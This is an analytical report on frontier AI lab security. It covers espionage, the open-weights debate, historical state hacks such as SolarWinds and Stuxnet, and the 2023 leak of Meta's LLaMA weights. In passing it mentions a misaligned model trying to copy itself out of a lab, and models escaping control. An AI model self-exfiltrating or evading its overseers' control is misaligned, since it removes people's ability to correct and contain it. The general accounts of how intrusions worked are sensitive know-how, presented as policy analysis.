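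Spying on rivals can lower or raise the risk, depending on what the spies find. For example, a developer might plan to skip its last three months of safety tests if it believes a rival is close behind. Accurate intelligence would lead it to run those tests if it had overestimated the rival's progress, but to skip them if the rival was closer than it had realised.

Either way, the spies need to learn only how far the rival has got, which does not require its weights. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use this distinction in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues that no state can safely try to dominate the world through AI because its rivals could sabotage the project first. Rivals learn which projects to worry about through espionage. In their example of how such a conflict might escalate, the mildest step is spying on developers' messages and devices, and the next includes stealing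 weights and covertly attacking training runs. They also want states to keep the weights of the most advanced systems away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

Their argument still conflicts with the case for extraordinary security. They want states to agree not to fortify their largest data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences, because a project that nobody can sabotage would alarm everyone else. A lab that reached SL5 might cause that alarm. A limit on outgoing data would be easier to reconcile with their view, because it makes weights hard to copy but does little to stop a spy from reading staff email or a saboteur from inserting harmful code.

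Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest a way to check on rivals without spies, in which AI systems would inspect a project's code on site and report only whether it kept to agreed limits. They call the idea speculative. Until something like it works, governments will probably keep spying to find out what their rivals are building.

### Who should have powerful models

Advocates of open weights objected to keeping the best models in a few companies' hands. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023), co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, responded to a proposal for government-backed safety standards for frontier models. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, so such rules would leave the public with a restricted service while a few companies kept the full model. He expected that people who wanted power would then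 try to get the full model too, either by spending $100 million or so on training one or through blackmail, bribery and deception, and that the most powerful technology would end up with the rich and the unscrupulous.

This is close to Ladish and Heim's premise that weights are valuable and hard to secure. They concluded that labs should greatly improve their security, whereas Howard concluded that society should not rely on it. He favoured open models, regulation of high-risk uses, and a duty to disclose any plan to connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He thought most people would use the models to create and protect, so a wide range of experts could find and counter threats.

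Others made similar arguments late in 2023. More than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, including the security specialist Bruce Schneier and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. They accepted that people could abuse open models, but said that the same was true of proprietary technology and that public scrutiny made technology safer. According to The Decoder, LeCun also feared that regulating open-source AI would leave a handful of American and Chinese companies in control, with serious risks to democracy and cultural diversity.

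Karnofsky had taken the opposite view that February in *What AI companies can do today to help*. He accepted that releasing models openly might have other benefits, but he thought it could feed hype, speed up development and make safety standards harder to enforce. He also worried that AI might eventually become far more powerful than nuclear weapons, in which case giving everyone access as soon as possible would be the wrong goal. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) looked for a middle position in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They wanted to preserve the benefits of open release where it was safe, and they examined other ways to get those benefits when a model is too dangerous to publish.

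Part of this dispute is whether attackers or defenders gain more from access to a model. Suppose a million people have a model and ten of them want to use it for mass murder. The other 999,990 make everyone safer only if they can stop all ten. With software they often can, because one person who finds a flaw can protect everyone who installs the fix. In Anthropic's 2026 statement, Amodei worried that biology would be different, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

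Howard proposed countering dangers of this kind by securing the equipment an attacker would need, such as machines that print DNA. He granted that this would be a big job, but thought it much smaller than controlling the world's computers. Securing equipment would not help much if Amodei is right that the materials are easy to get. Neither of them offers a measurement of this, and it could differ between biology and hacking.

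The two sides are closer on lab security than on open release, because theft doesn't give advocates of openness what they want. A state that steals a model will probably keep its copy secret, so outside researchers can't examine it and small companies can't build on it. By Howard's reasoning, the theft gives another powerful group an advantage over everyone else. Someone who prefers open models can therefore still want labs to protect the models they keep closed.

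But openness becomes more attractive if that protection is bound to fail. Pablo Chavez compared essays that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published in July 2024, and asked whether AI espionage was preventable and whether open models threatened national security. If any capable state can steal a closed model, keeping it closed denies it mainly to people who obey the law and to attackers too weak to steal it. The disagreement between Howard and Amodei bears on whether those weaker attackers are dangerous enough to justify secrecy.

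Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter that Amodei was answering, repeated the argument in July 2026. Its signatories wrote that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" and warned that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also admitted that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies as signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Many of them sell chips, computing or software that people use with open models, while Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to closed ones. Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever asked for a ban on open weights.

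Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. That may well be true for a hospital or a bank that runs such a model on its own machines, but it does not address Karnofsky's worry about what other people would do with their copies.

Even Meta, the best-known corporate advocate of openness, came to accept some limit. Fortune (2025) quoted Zuckerberg as writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. A year later he called control by a single entity AI's biggest risk, and Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta would resume some open releases. A company that publishes some models but holds back the most dangerous ones still has to guard the weights a thief would most want.

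### Whether the labs deserve the protection

Good security protects a lab's lead whether or not the lab is careful. The EA Forum reader who had asked which secrets were worth keeping also asked whether totalitarian governments could use better security methods as easily as well-meaning labs. The reader thought they could if the work produced papers and tools that everyone can adopt. If each organisation has to build its own defences, specialists can at least choose whom they help. Ladish was not very worried. But his answer was mostly about people misusing hacking skills, so it did not resolve the question of a reckless lab with excellent defences.

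Security might also make the race worse. In the earlier example of a developer with a 12-month lead and a thief who needs one month, perfect security extends the winner's sole possession of the model from one month to 12. Both sides then have more to gain from winning and more to fear from losing, which gives them more reason to hurry. Peter Jordan reasoned in a note on the EA Forum that every step towards a world without theft makes investing and racing more appealing.

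Jordan also saw a problem with this reasoning. If it were right, companies would be reluctant to invest while states can steal the results, but they have invested enormous sums. In 2022, a LessWrong reader wondered whether fear of theft was holding back billion-dollar training runs. Another offered a possible explanation for why companies invest despite the risk, which is that film studios and software companies also spend hundreds of millions of dollars on files that are easy to copy. If weak security did little to slow the race, stronger security may do little to speed it up, though that could change once governments are paying for the race and care more about military advantage than sales.

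The fullest argument that secrecy itself is dangerous came after the first warnings, in April 2025, when former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that the public typically learned of a new capability three to nine months after it appeared inside a company, and he expected the gap to grow. He thought that by the time a lab had AGI, a few dozen people might be responsible for working out whether it was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously.

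In this account, security gives the group a reason to keep others out. The White House would hesitate to consult outside experts, since each one might leak. A company could also involve the president early by asking for help keeping the technology from China. If an employee then tried to warn the public, the president would first think the employee was a traitor. Kokotajlo pointed out that the Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

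In 2023 Karnofsky had advised companies to minimise the risk of employees or investors leaking dangerous information, partly by choosing people who would support decisions that put humanity ahead of profit. Such screening is useful if a company does make those decisions, but if it doesn't, the screening could select for people who won't object, so the two problems are closely linked.

Kokotajlo wanted labs to guard their weights, including from terrorists, but to be more open about their work. He had once thought openness would intensify the race, but had come to believe that even without it, rivals would race about as hard as they could and the Chinese government would find out what was happening. He proposed that companies publish what their best internal systems can do, explain publicly why they consider them safe, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models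 they use internally. He admitted that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thought the extra scrutiny was worth it.

One reader replied that publicity would not change who held power, because the developers, or a government that took over from them, would still decide the system's goals. This is a serious objection to publicity as a remedy for concentrated power, but it weakens the safety argument less, because more people looking for faults could help even if they had no say in those goals.

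Security measures interfere with this scrutiny to different degrees, depending on what a lab is protecting. A limit on outgoing data stops someone from copying the weights but not from describing a dangerous test result to a journalist. Rules that restrict what each employee may know, or software that monitors their messages, can stop both. Outside researchers who study a model's inner workings also need more than an interface the lab monitors. Cleo Nardo (2026), in *Model access for third-parties*, warned of a growing gap between what staff and outsiders can use, and wanted the outside safety community to make closing it a top priority. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation and proposes common levels of access for outside evaluators.

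### Whether security displaces other work

A lab could stop every thief and still build a model that escapes its control, or sell access to customers who misuse it. Money and attention spent on stopping theft might have gone towards preventing those outcomes. *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series on AGI and national security, gives the usual reply that all other protective measures "are for naught" if a terrorist or rogue state can steal the model.

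Both positions make sense, depending on how good a lab's other safety work is. Suppose a good outcome requires that the developer handles its model safely and that nobody steals it, and that the two are independent. The chance of a good outcome is then the product of the two probabilities. The table uses invented figures to show how much raising either probability by ten percentage points would add to that chance.

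| Developer is safe if no theft | No theft | Good outcome | Added by 10 points of safety | Added by 10 points of security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 5 points | 1 point |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 80% | 20% | 16% | 2 points | 8 points |

Yudkowsky's pessimism in 2021 puts him close to the top row. Aschenbrenner's reply fits the bottom row, where a lab has most of its safety problems under control and could lose everything to a thief. The calculation exaggerates the harm from theft, since not every stolen model would lead to disaster. It also leaves out the resources needed for each ten points. With security teams as small as Anthropic's was in 2022, the first improvements in security probably required few resources.

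Security and alignment work also compete less than their shared budget suggests. Most security engineers could not do alignment research instead, and some of what they build helps with both. A limit on outgoing data, for example, would hinder both a spy and a misaligned model that tried to copy itself elsewhere. Situational Awareness therefore describes security as the first line of defence against uncontrolled AI. Protecting the weights does much less to prevent misuse through normal access, because a customer who tricks the model into helping with an attack doesn't need them.

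The reader who had asked about secrets suggested that security specialists protect nuclear weapons from cyberattack instead, reasoning that an AI could most easily cause a catastrophe with weapons that already exist. Ladish saw some value in this for relations between nuclear powers, but doubted that it would reduce the risk from superintelligent AI, which could still use drones or biological weapons.

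The competition becomes significant at the higher security levels. If SL5 took a third of a company's budget, as Ladish guessed, safety research would almost certainly get fewer resources. Expensive requirements can also distort the rest of a safety policy. GovAI reports that Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its scaling policy in February 2026. Under the old version, declaring that a model had reached a higher level of capability would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. A demanding security rule could therefore make a company slower to admit that a model is dangerous, which could also delay its precautions against misuse and loss of control.

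## What past state cyber operations show about AI labs

In 2022 Ladish and Heim had no stolen frontier model to cite, so they cited other high-stakes targets that had been compromised: the Manhattan Project, American drone companies, iPhone owners, Twitter and the chip designer Nvidia. They also referred readers to Muehlhauser's list of high-stakes breaches. Ladish added further cases in his 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, and Aschenbrenner gave a longer list in *Situational Awareness*. The argument was that if attackers could get into organisations like these, they could get into AI labs.

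The table sets the main cases beside the part of an AI lab that each most resembles.

| Case | Attacker | What the attacker got | Counterpart at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1940s | Soviet intelligence, through insiders | Bomb designs and research results | Research ideas that staff carry in their heads |
| F-35 fighter, 2007 | Chinese hackers | Design data | Files that suppliers hold |
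| US drone companies, 2011–2013 | Chinese hackers | Designs | Source code and technical documents |
| Iranian uranium enrichment, 2009–2010 | Unproven; American and Israeli services suspected | Nothing, but centrifuges destroyed themselves | An isolated training cluster |
| US Office of Personnel Management, from 2013 | Chinese state hackers | More than 20 million personal records | Details useful for recruiting or blackmailing staff |
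| SolarWinds, from 2019 | Russian foreign intelligence | Emails, documents and certificates | Software from outside suppliers |
| Pegasus phone hacking | Governments, using a commercial tool | Everything on the target's phone | Researchers' phones |
| Twitter, 2020 | Probably teenagers | Control of famous people's accounts | Internal administrative tools |
| Nvidia, 2022 | The Lapsus$ group, probably mostly teenagers | Source code, chip information, 71,000 staff logins | Source code and staff accounts |

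### Secrets taken from weapons programmes

The Manhattan Project lost its secrets despite a serious effort to keep them. Its counterintelligence agents posed as electricians, painters and gamblers, and one worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years, according to *Atom Bomb Espionage*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists. The article also cites the project's official history, which records more than 1,500 leak investigations. Soviet agents still got in, and identifying them did not always stop them. In *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, Klehr and Haynes describe how the FBI and Army Intelligence identified the chemist Clarence Hiskey as a spy and watched his Soviet controller, yet Hiskey got away with it.

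The historian John Earl Haynes says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies* that the Soviets learned from their spies "what worked and what didn't work". This let them skip the Americans' dead ends and build a bomb in a fraction of the time, though Haynes is certain they would eventually have built one without spies. The case is a precedent for the theft of research ideas from AI labs, rather than model weights.

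Secrecy also succeeded in the same field, in an episode that Situational Awareness retells from Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb. In the autumn of 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons, and he reluctantly agreed not to publish the result after Leo Szilard pressed him. Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe got the same measurement wrong. The Germans had no published figure to check it against, so they turned from graphite to heavy water, a choice that Aschenbrenner thinks doomed their project. American secrecy therefore worked against Germany, at least on this point, but not against the Soviet Union, which had sympathisers inside the American project.

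States still look for insiders, and they no longer need ideological converts to find them. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Cyber Threat Snapshot* (2025) describes North Korean IT workers who infiltrated American companies through remote jobs. *Significant Cyber Events* (2025), a timeline kept by the American think tank CSIS, reports that in March 2025 a network of front companies linked to a Chinese technology firm used recruitment advertisements to target recently dismissed federal employees. AI labs are open to the same approaches when they hire remote engineers or lay people off.

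In the drone case, which Ladish and Heim quote from Muehlhauser's list, Chinese hackers reportedly targeted more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013, including major defence contractors, and stole designs. Few of the other cases include the number of targets, but this one doesn't include how many companies kept the hackers out, so it gives no failure rate.

How much the stolen designs helped China is also hard to judge. China was by then selling drones that resembled the American Predator for less than $1 million each, according to Truthdig's *Hacking of U.S. Exposes China's Plan to Manufacture Drones*. But Ian Easton, a military analyst quoted in a news report archived on the BreachExchange mailing list, called cyber-espionage one tool in a years-long effort to buy or develop drones with whatever technology was available. Judging by the resemblance alone might therefore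 overstate the hackers' contribution.

CSIS's *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022) dates the theft of F-35 data to 2007. Ladish said that the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the fighter's intellectual property alone, and that China used a lot of what it stole to build a similar aircraft. He said the hackers broke into some of the less secure of the many companies that worked on the plane, then used that access to reach others. *Chinese Hackers Hit Drone Sector in Supply Chain Attacks* (Dissent, 2025) reports the security company Trend Micro's finding that a group with suspected Chinese links used the same approach in two campaigns in Taiwan and South Korea between 2023 and 2024.

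The F-35's plans are more like a lab's source code and chip designs than its weights. An aircraft manufacturer has to share its plans with the many companies that make the parts. A lab does not need to give its suppliers the weights unless it runs the model in someone else's data centre.

### Break-ins at well-defended organisations

The SolarWinds attack is the strongest precedent, although the 2022 essay does not mention it. SolarWinds makes software that companies use to manage their networks. As Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris, the attackers, a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service, first targeted firms that resell Microsoft products and often keep some access to their customers' systems. Inside those networks, they used a flaw in Microsoft's login system to collect every username and password. They probably got into SolarWinds the same way.

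At SolarWinds, the attackers tampered with the system that turns the developers' code into a finished product. The developers saw only their own code, but customers received a version with a backdoor. After months of testing, the attackers let the altered update go out to 18,000 organisations, then chose more than 200 of them to exploit, including Microsoft, Cisco, the Pentagon and the cybersecurity company FireEye. The malware stayed inactive for about two weeks and disguised its messages as ordinary SolarWinds traffic. People directed every intrusion by hand. The attackers had about 14 months before FireEye noticed something odd.

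AI labs also install updates from outside suppliers, so this is good evidence that a capable state could get into one. It is weaker evidence about what the state could take once inside. Nevo cautioned that taking some documents from the Pentagon is very different from taking all of them, and the victims have mostly not disclosed what they lost. He also thought that every specific attack is preventable and that more layers of defence would have helped, but it is difficult to prevent so many different attacks.

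States have continued to carry out large hacks since then. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that the Salt Typhoon operation targeted 80 countries and may have given the hackers access to data from nearly every American.

Pegasus differs from the other precedents because governments can buy it. The Israeli company NSO Group sells it to them for the kind of iPhone attack that DasSarma described. A successful attack lets the attacker read everything on the phone and record through its camera and microphone. According to CSIS's *Significant Cyber Events* (2021), several countries used Pegasus on activists, politicians and journalists in July 2021. A government without highly skilled hackers of its own can therefore buy access to a researcher's phone for a few million dollars.

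A phone holds messages and login codes rather than terabytes of weights, so hacking one is only a first step toward stealing a model. Each use of the tool also risks exposing it. Google's researchers analyzed this attack and published how it worked, and as Ladish pointed out, an attacker whose flaw is discovered has to spend millions of dollars on another. He concluded that the most capable states can break into almost any target but have to choose their targets with some care.

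Aschenbrenner's list includes the infiltration of an isolated nuclear weapons programme, by which he appears to mean Stuxnet. Martin's *Cyber vulnerability* recounts how Iranian centrifuges for enriching uranium began to spin out of control and destroy themselves in 2009 and 2010. Investigators traced the failures to a computer worm, and suspicion fell on American and Israeli intelligence. Stuxnet is an important warning about sabotage because RAND's SL5 relies on an isolated network. But it is not an example of stealing terabytes of data from such a network, since the attackers only had to get a small program in.

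### Cases that show weak defences

Three of the other break-ins took much less skill or met much less resistance. In 2020, hackers manipulated a few Twitter employees into giving up their credentials, then used the company's internal tools to take over the accounts of Elon Musk, Bill Gates and others. Ladish and Heim thought teenagers had probably done it, and they saw early hints that teenagers were also behind the 2022 attack on Nvidia. Ladish later said that calling Lapsus$, the group that attacked Nvidia, a group of teenagers was only a slight exaggeration. Its members got into Nvidia purely by deceiving people and needed no zero-days. They also stole source code from Microsoft and broke into Okta, a company that manages other companies' logins.

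These cases support the warnings in one way. If teenagers could get into a company as valuable as Nvidia, a state could have done so too, and a small lab with two part-time security staff was unlikely to do better. But the cases don't show that labs needed extraordinary security rather than good security. Ladish and Heim wrote that good practice and more effort could have limited both attacks or made them much more expensive, and Ladish described Lapsus$ as the kind of attacker that SL3 should stop. These two examples alone would justify training help desks and tightening logins, but not building an isolated data centre.

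The breach at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles security clearances for American government employees, exposed more than 20 million people's records and 5.6 million fingerprint files, according to *Entries Tagged "data breaches"*, a collection of Schneier's blog posts. Ladish added that the CIA had kept its own staff out of the database, but that the Chinese government could still identify CIA officers working undercover as diplomats because, unlike real diplomats, they had no files there.

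The breach of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) was carried out by a state, and the stakes were very high. Straub argues in *Cybersecurity Incidents Can be Unwelcome Wakeup Calls for Unprepared Agencies* that poor security at the agency contributed to it. The breach is therefore evidence that an organisation can protect its data badly even when it has strong reasons to protect it well. This is relevant to AI labs, which also had strong reasons to protect their data.

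Aschenbrenner's list mixes strong and weak cases. He credits the feats on it to "nation-states (or less advanced actors)", so readers can't tell which ones required a state. Some may never have been used in a real attack. One item is stealing a password from the noise of a computer, and Nevo attributed a similar technique to a research paper, in which malware on a phone listened to someone typing on a nearby computer. Research like this shows that a technique is possible but doesn't establish that any state has used it.

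### What the public record leaves out

The famous breaches could fit almost any rate of success for attackers, because nobody lists the attacks that failed. Suppose states seriously attack 100 well-defended organisations and the public hears of five breaches. Ten attacks may have succeeded, with half becoming public, which would make the chance of a breach 10%. Or 90 may have succeeded, with one in 18 becoming public, which would make it 90%.

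The number of public breaches is N × p × d, where N is the number of attacks, p is the share that succeed, and d is the share of successes that become public. A list of public breaches gives only this product. Calculating p also requires N and d, which the attackers know better than anyone else.

Failed attacks are also less newsworthy. If 10% of attacks succeed, and the public learns of half the successes but only 1% of the failures, then about 85% of the incidents it hears about are successes. Someone who follows the news closely would think that few state attacks fail, when 90% do. Security specialists have a further reason to dwell on successful attacks, because an expert who dismisses a real danger looks foolish, while people soon forget a warning about an attack that never came.

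CSIS says its list of Chinese espionage covers only reported cases and so probably understates the problem. Dark Reading's *6 Shocking Intellectual Property Breaches* notes that companies generally have to disclose the loss of customers' personal data but not the theft of their own intellectual property, so many keep quiet. Model weights are intellectual property, so their theft is among the crimes least likely to appear on a public list.

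Ladish thought that most state attacks go undetected. He based this on leaked records from America's National Security Agency (NSA), in which most of the names on target lists do not appear in any public account of a breach. These records are better evidence than a set of anecdotes because they come from the attacker. But the agency may have failed to breach some of those targets, or never tried, and these would also be missing from public accounts.

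Evidence of organizations successfully protecting their secrets is scarce, but Situational Awareness gives the example of trading firms. Several people told Aschenbrenner that an hour's conversation with a competitor would wipe out their firm's advantage, yet such firms keep their secrets and stay profitable. Their continued profits suggest the secrets haven't leaked, because a leak would reduce them. But the firms' rivals are other traders, and there is no sign that a top intelligence service has ever made these firms a priority.

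The record of past breaches also exaggerates the danger to a lab's lead, because fighter programmes and personnel records need protection for decades, while a model stays at the frontier for perhaps a year or two. The political scientist Scott Sagan observes in a Stanford News article (2017) that a betrayal by an insider may be unlikely on any given day but becomes very likely over the years. The same applies to break-ins. If a state has a 5% chance of breaching a target in any one year, the chance that it has done so is 64% after 20 years but only about 7% after 18 months. A model that could help with mass killing is an exception, because a lab would have to guard it for much longer.

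SolarWinds alone shows that a state can break into companies with good security and stay there for more than a year. After that breach, a lab in 2022 could not reasonably assume that standard practice would keep every state out. The cases do not show how often states succeed against such companies or what resources an operation takes. A forecaster could therefore accept every case in the table and still put the chance of a successful break-in at a given lab anywhere from 10% to 90%.

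### From stolen documents to stolen weights

An intruder who gets into a lab's network may also fail to get the weights out. After stealing the design of a bomb, the Soviet Union still had to make plutonium, and China still had to build its fighter. That work took years, which gave the victims some time to respond. A thief with enough chips can run a stolen model almost at once, so a theft of weights could matter much sooner than the weapons thefts did. Aschenbrenner thought that GPT-4's weights would be of little use to China without the recipe behind them, but he expected that to change once a model could do AI research.

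The size of model weights helps defenders because it forces an attacker to choose between speed and stealth. Most of what the attackers took in these cases was designs, documents, emails and source code, which are generally much smaller than the terabytes that RAND gives for a frontier model. To remove two terabytes within a week, an intruder would have to send out nearly 300 gigabytes a day. Over the 14 months that the SolarWinds attackers had, less than five gigabytes a day would be enough. At many companies nobody would notice that amount, though a strict limit on outgoing data could still block it. The slower theft would also leave the attacker with a model more than a year old.

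A model's size is little protection against someone who can carry a disk out of the building. Information Security Buzz describes an NSA contractor who kept 50 terabytes of classified information at home, enough to fill 25 copies of a two-terabyte model, even though he worked for one of the most security-conscious organisations in the world. A limit on network traffic would not have stopped him. A lab that relies on such a limit also has to control every drive that enters or leaves the building and search the people it trusts most.

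## The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights in March 2023

In March 2023 the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA appeared online for anyone to download. Meta was already sending copies to researchers who asked for them, so nobody had to break into a secure building to get them. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. People on opposing sides of the debates about lab security and open weights took the leak as support for their own positions.

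### From the application form to the torrent

Meta announced LLaMA, a large language model, on 24 February 2023. *Introducing LLaMA* (Meta, 2023) explained that few researchers had the computing power to train or run such models, which made it harder to study faults such as bias and false statements. The licence allowed only noncommercial research. To prevent misuse, Meta would decide case by case which academics, industry laboratories, and people in government and civil society could have a copy.

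LLaMA came in four versions. The file sizes in the table are calculated from the number of weights, at the usual 16 bits per weight and at the 4 bits that hobbyists soon used.

| Version | Weights | Training text | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion tokens | 13 GB | 3 GB |
| 13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion tokens | 26 GB | 7 GB |
| 33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens | 65 GB | 16 GB |
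| 65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens | 130 GB | 33 GB |

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril et al., 2023) reported that the 13B version beat GPT-3, a model more than ten times as large, on most benchmarks. It also found the 65B version competitive with the best models that Google and DeepMind had publicly described.

On Friday 3 March someone posted a torrent of the files on the message board 4chan. A torrent lets people download a file from one another's computers, so no single website has to host it. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* noted that somebody had asked Meta to add the torrent link to its own code page.

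Shawn Presser, an independent researcher, described what happened next in an interview he posted under the name shawwn. The torrent was slow, so he looked through the files that had already arrived and found the download link Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. The link still worked, and the models downloaded from Meta's own servers at 220 megabytes a second, fast enough to get all four versions in about 18 minutes. Presser told other people, and Meta shut the link off within two hours. Ninety minutes later he had copied everything to another hosting service, from which he assumed thousands of people downloaded it.

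The link is also the best clue to who was responsible. Meta sent such links to people it had approved, so Presser thought the leaker was one of them rather than a Meta employee. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter also blamed an unknown person with approved access. Someone may instead have taken the link from an approved researcher. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that Meta would not discuss the leak's origin, but that an engineer who compared the leaked files with the official ones said they matched.

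Meta's vetting seems to have been light. One applicant entered "None" in the required field for previous publications and still got the weights quickly.

### Meta's response

Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice in a statement that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Guzman (2023), in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate*, reported on 8 March that the company also said it would keep sharing models with researchers.

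Meanwhile, Meta tried to get the copies taken down. It sent a copyright notice dated 20 March to GitHub, the main website for sharing code. GitHub applied the notice to the repository Meta had complained about and to other users' copies of it, 403 repositories in total. Copyright gave Meta some power over websites with a known address and a legal department, but hardly any over a torrent or files already on thousands of private machines.

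### What people built

Most people did not own a computer that could run the largest version of LLaMA, but the smaller versions could run on an ordinary laptop with llama.cpp, a program that stores each weight in 4 bits to save memory. Georgi Gerganov, the programmer who wrote it, said he did so in an evening and did not know whether it worked correctly. On 11 March, eight days after the torrent appeared, Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, described running the 7B version on a laptop the night before and the 13B version that morning.

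Two days later, a team at Stanford published *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), a chatbot built on the 7B version. The team had trained it to follow instructions with 52,000 examples, for less than $600. In a preliminary evaluation, it behaved much like one of OpenAI's commercial models. A week earlier, Presser had guessed that turning LLaMA into something like ChatGPT might take a year or two.

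Stanford got the copy of LLaMA it used for Alpaca from Meta by the approved route, according to VentureBeat (2023), though Alpaca is often mentioned as a result of the leak. The leak allowed people without approval to repeat the work. VentureBeat also reports Meta's count of more than 7,000 Llama derivatives by the autumn of 2023. That count appears to include models built on Llama 2, which Meta released openly in July, so on its own it is weak evidence of the leak's effect.

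Some of this would have happened without the leak, and even without Meta's research programme. LLaMA's training data was all public, and in April the startup Together released RedPajama, a reconstruction of it. Anyone with enough computing power could then train a similar model from scratch. Training the 65B version had taken about 21 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 chips, or roughly a million chip-hours. At Presser's figure of $2 an hour to run an A100, that comes to about $2 million, and RAND's figure for GPT-4 is nearly 40 times as much.

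### The senators' letter

On 6 June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and the senior Republican of a US Senate subcommittee on technology, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks in the letter, which Hawley's office published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023). They argued that Meta should have known that the model would spread, and that it seemed to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk beforehand.

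They accepted that open models could help outsiders find and fix faults, and that AI might otherwise end up in the hands of a few companies. But they thought a company could more easily update and control a centralised model when people abused it. For example, they wrote that ChatGPT would refuse to write a note pretending to be from someone's son in need of money, while LLaMA would write it.

The senators could point to only modest examples of actual misuse. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had taken down Alpaca's public demo. The senators attributed the takedown to false information and troubling answers, while Taori and colleagues cited hosting costs and inadequate content filters. Meta could not withdraw the leaked LLaMA weights the way Stanford withdrew a demo it was hosting.

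The letter also asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting them use the model through an interface or on Meta's own machines. These questions were more relevant to security than the letter's examples of abuse. Researchers who could query the model but not download it might still have leaked its answers or their passwords, but they would have had no copy of the weights to post on 4chan. This restriction would also have made some of their research harder.

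### Two readings of the same event

To people already worried about lab security, the leak seemed to show that a developer could not share a powerful model with selected outsiders and keep it from everyone else. Ladish wrote on Twitter that people should expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a race to the bottom in which developers went from tightly controlling their models to spreading them as widely as possible. He argued that each additional model in circulation raised the odds that somebody would discover a dangerous ability in one. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* called secure deployment "more of a pipe dream".

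The Center for AI Safety's newsletter concluded more narrowly that nobody yet had good ways to share models securely. It suggested borrowing a method from film studios, which mark each copy they send to critics so that they can trace leaks. A developer might encrypt the weights or plant a hidden feature that identified each recipient's copy. However, Presser thought Meta could already identify the leaker by checking the link in the torrent against its own list. If he was right, Meta's ability to trace the leak did not prevent it. Hidden marks would deter only recipients who knew about them and feared the consequences, and could not recover a leaked copy.

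Supporters of openness welcomed the leak. Matthew Di Ferrante, the engineer who had checked the files, told The Verge that open systems were good on balance because they prevented a monopoly. Presser expected the gains to outweigh the harm by at least ten to one. Schneier on Security's *Open-Source LLMs* described how programmers immediately improved the model and got it to do things nobody had anticipated. Researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use of language models for some time, yet there seemed to be no documented cases.

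The Verge quoted that last remark five days after the torrent appeared. It was a fair reply to earlier predictions about language models, but it came far too early to be evidence about LLaMA. The lack of reported harm since then is not conclusive either, because a phishing email does not show which model wrote it. The absence of visible harm is much stronger evidence that the leak caused no catastrophe than that it caused no rise in fraud.

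Stella Biderman, who ran the open research group EleutherAI, was less pleased than other supporters of openness. She thought the leak would damage trust between companies and academics and make companies less willing to share.

These readings are mostly compatible. Meta had permanently lost control of the weights, as the security side said, and the weights were not very dangerous. Ladish came close to accepting the second point. In his 2024 interview with AXRP, he said that a Llama 2 model with its refusals removed would answer any question but was "just not that smart". He agreed that it was useful to compare the model with what a person could find through a search engine, but he thought this left out the larger question of what happens when developers release much more powerful systems.

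### Which warnings the leak tests

As far as anyone outside Meta can tell, the leaker had legitimate access to the weights and passed them on. For security purposes, that makes the leaker an insider, even if they did not work at Meta. There is no sign of a break-in or government involvement. Meta also did not guard LLaMA closely. On the scale RAND published a year later, a lab at SL2 or above keeps its weights only on servers, so Meta's programme of giving copies to outsiders would not meet even SL2.

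The leak is good evidence that nobody can recall published weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point about openly released weights and adds that developers cannot make sure users install later fixes.

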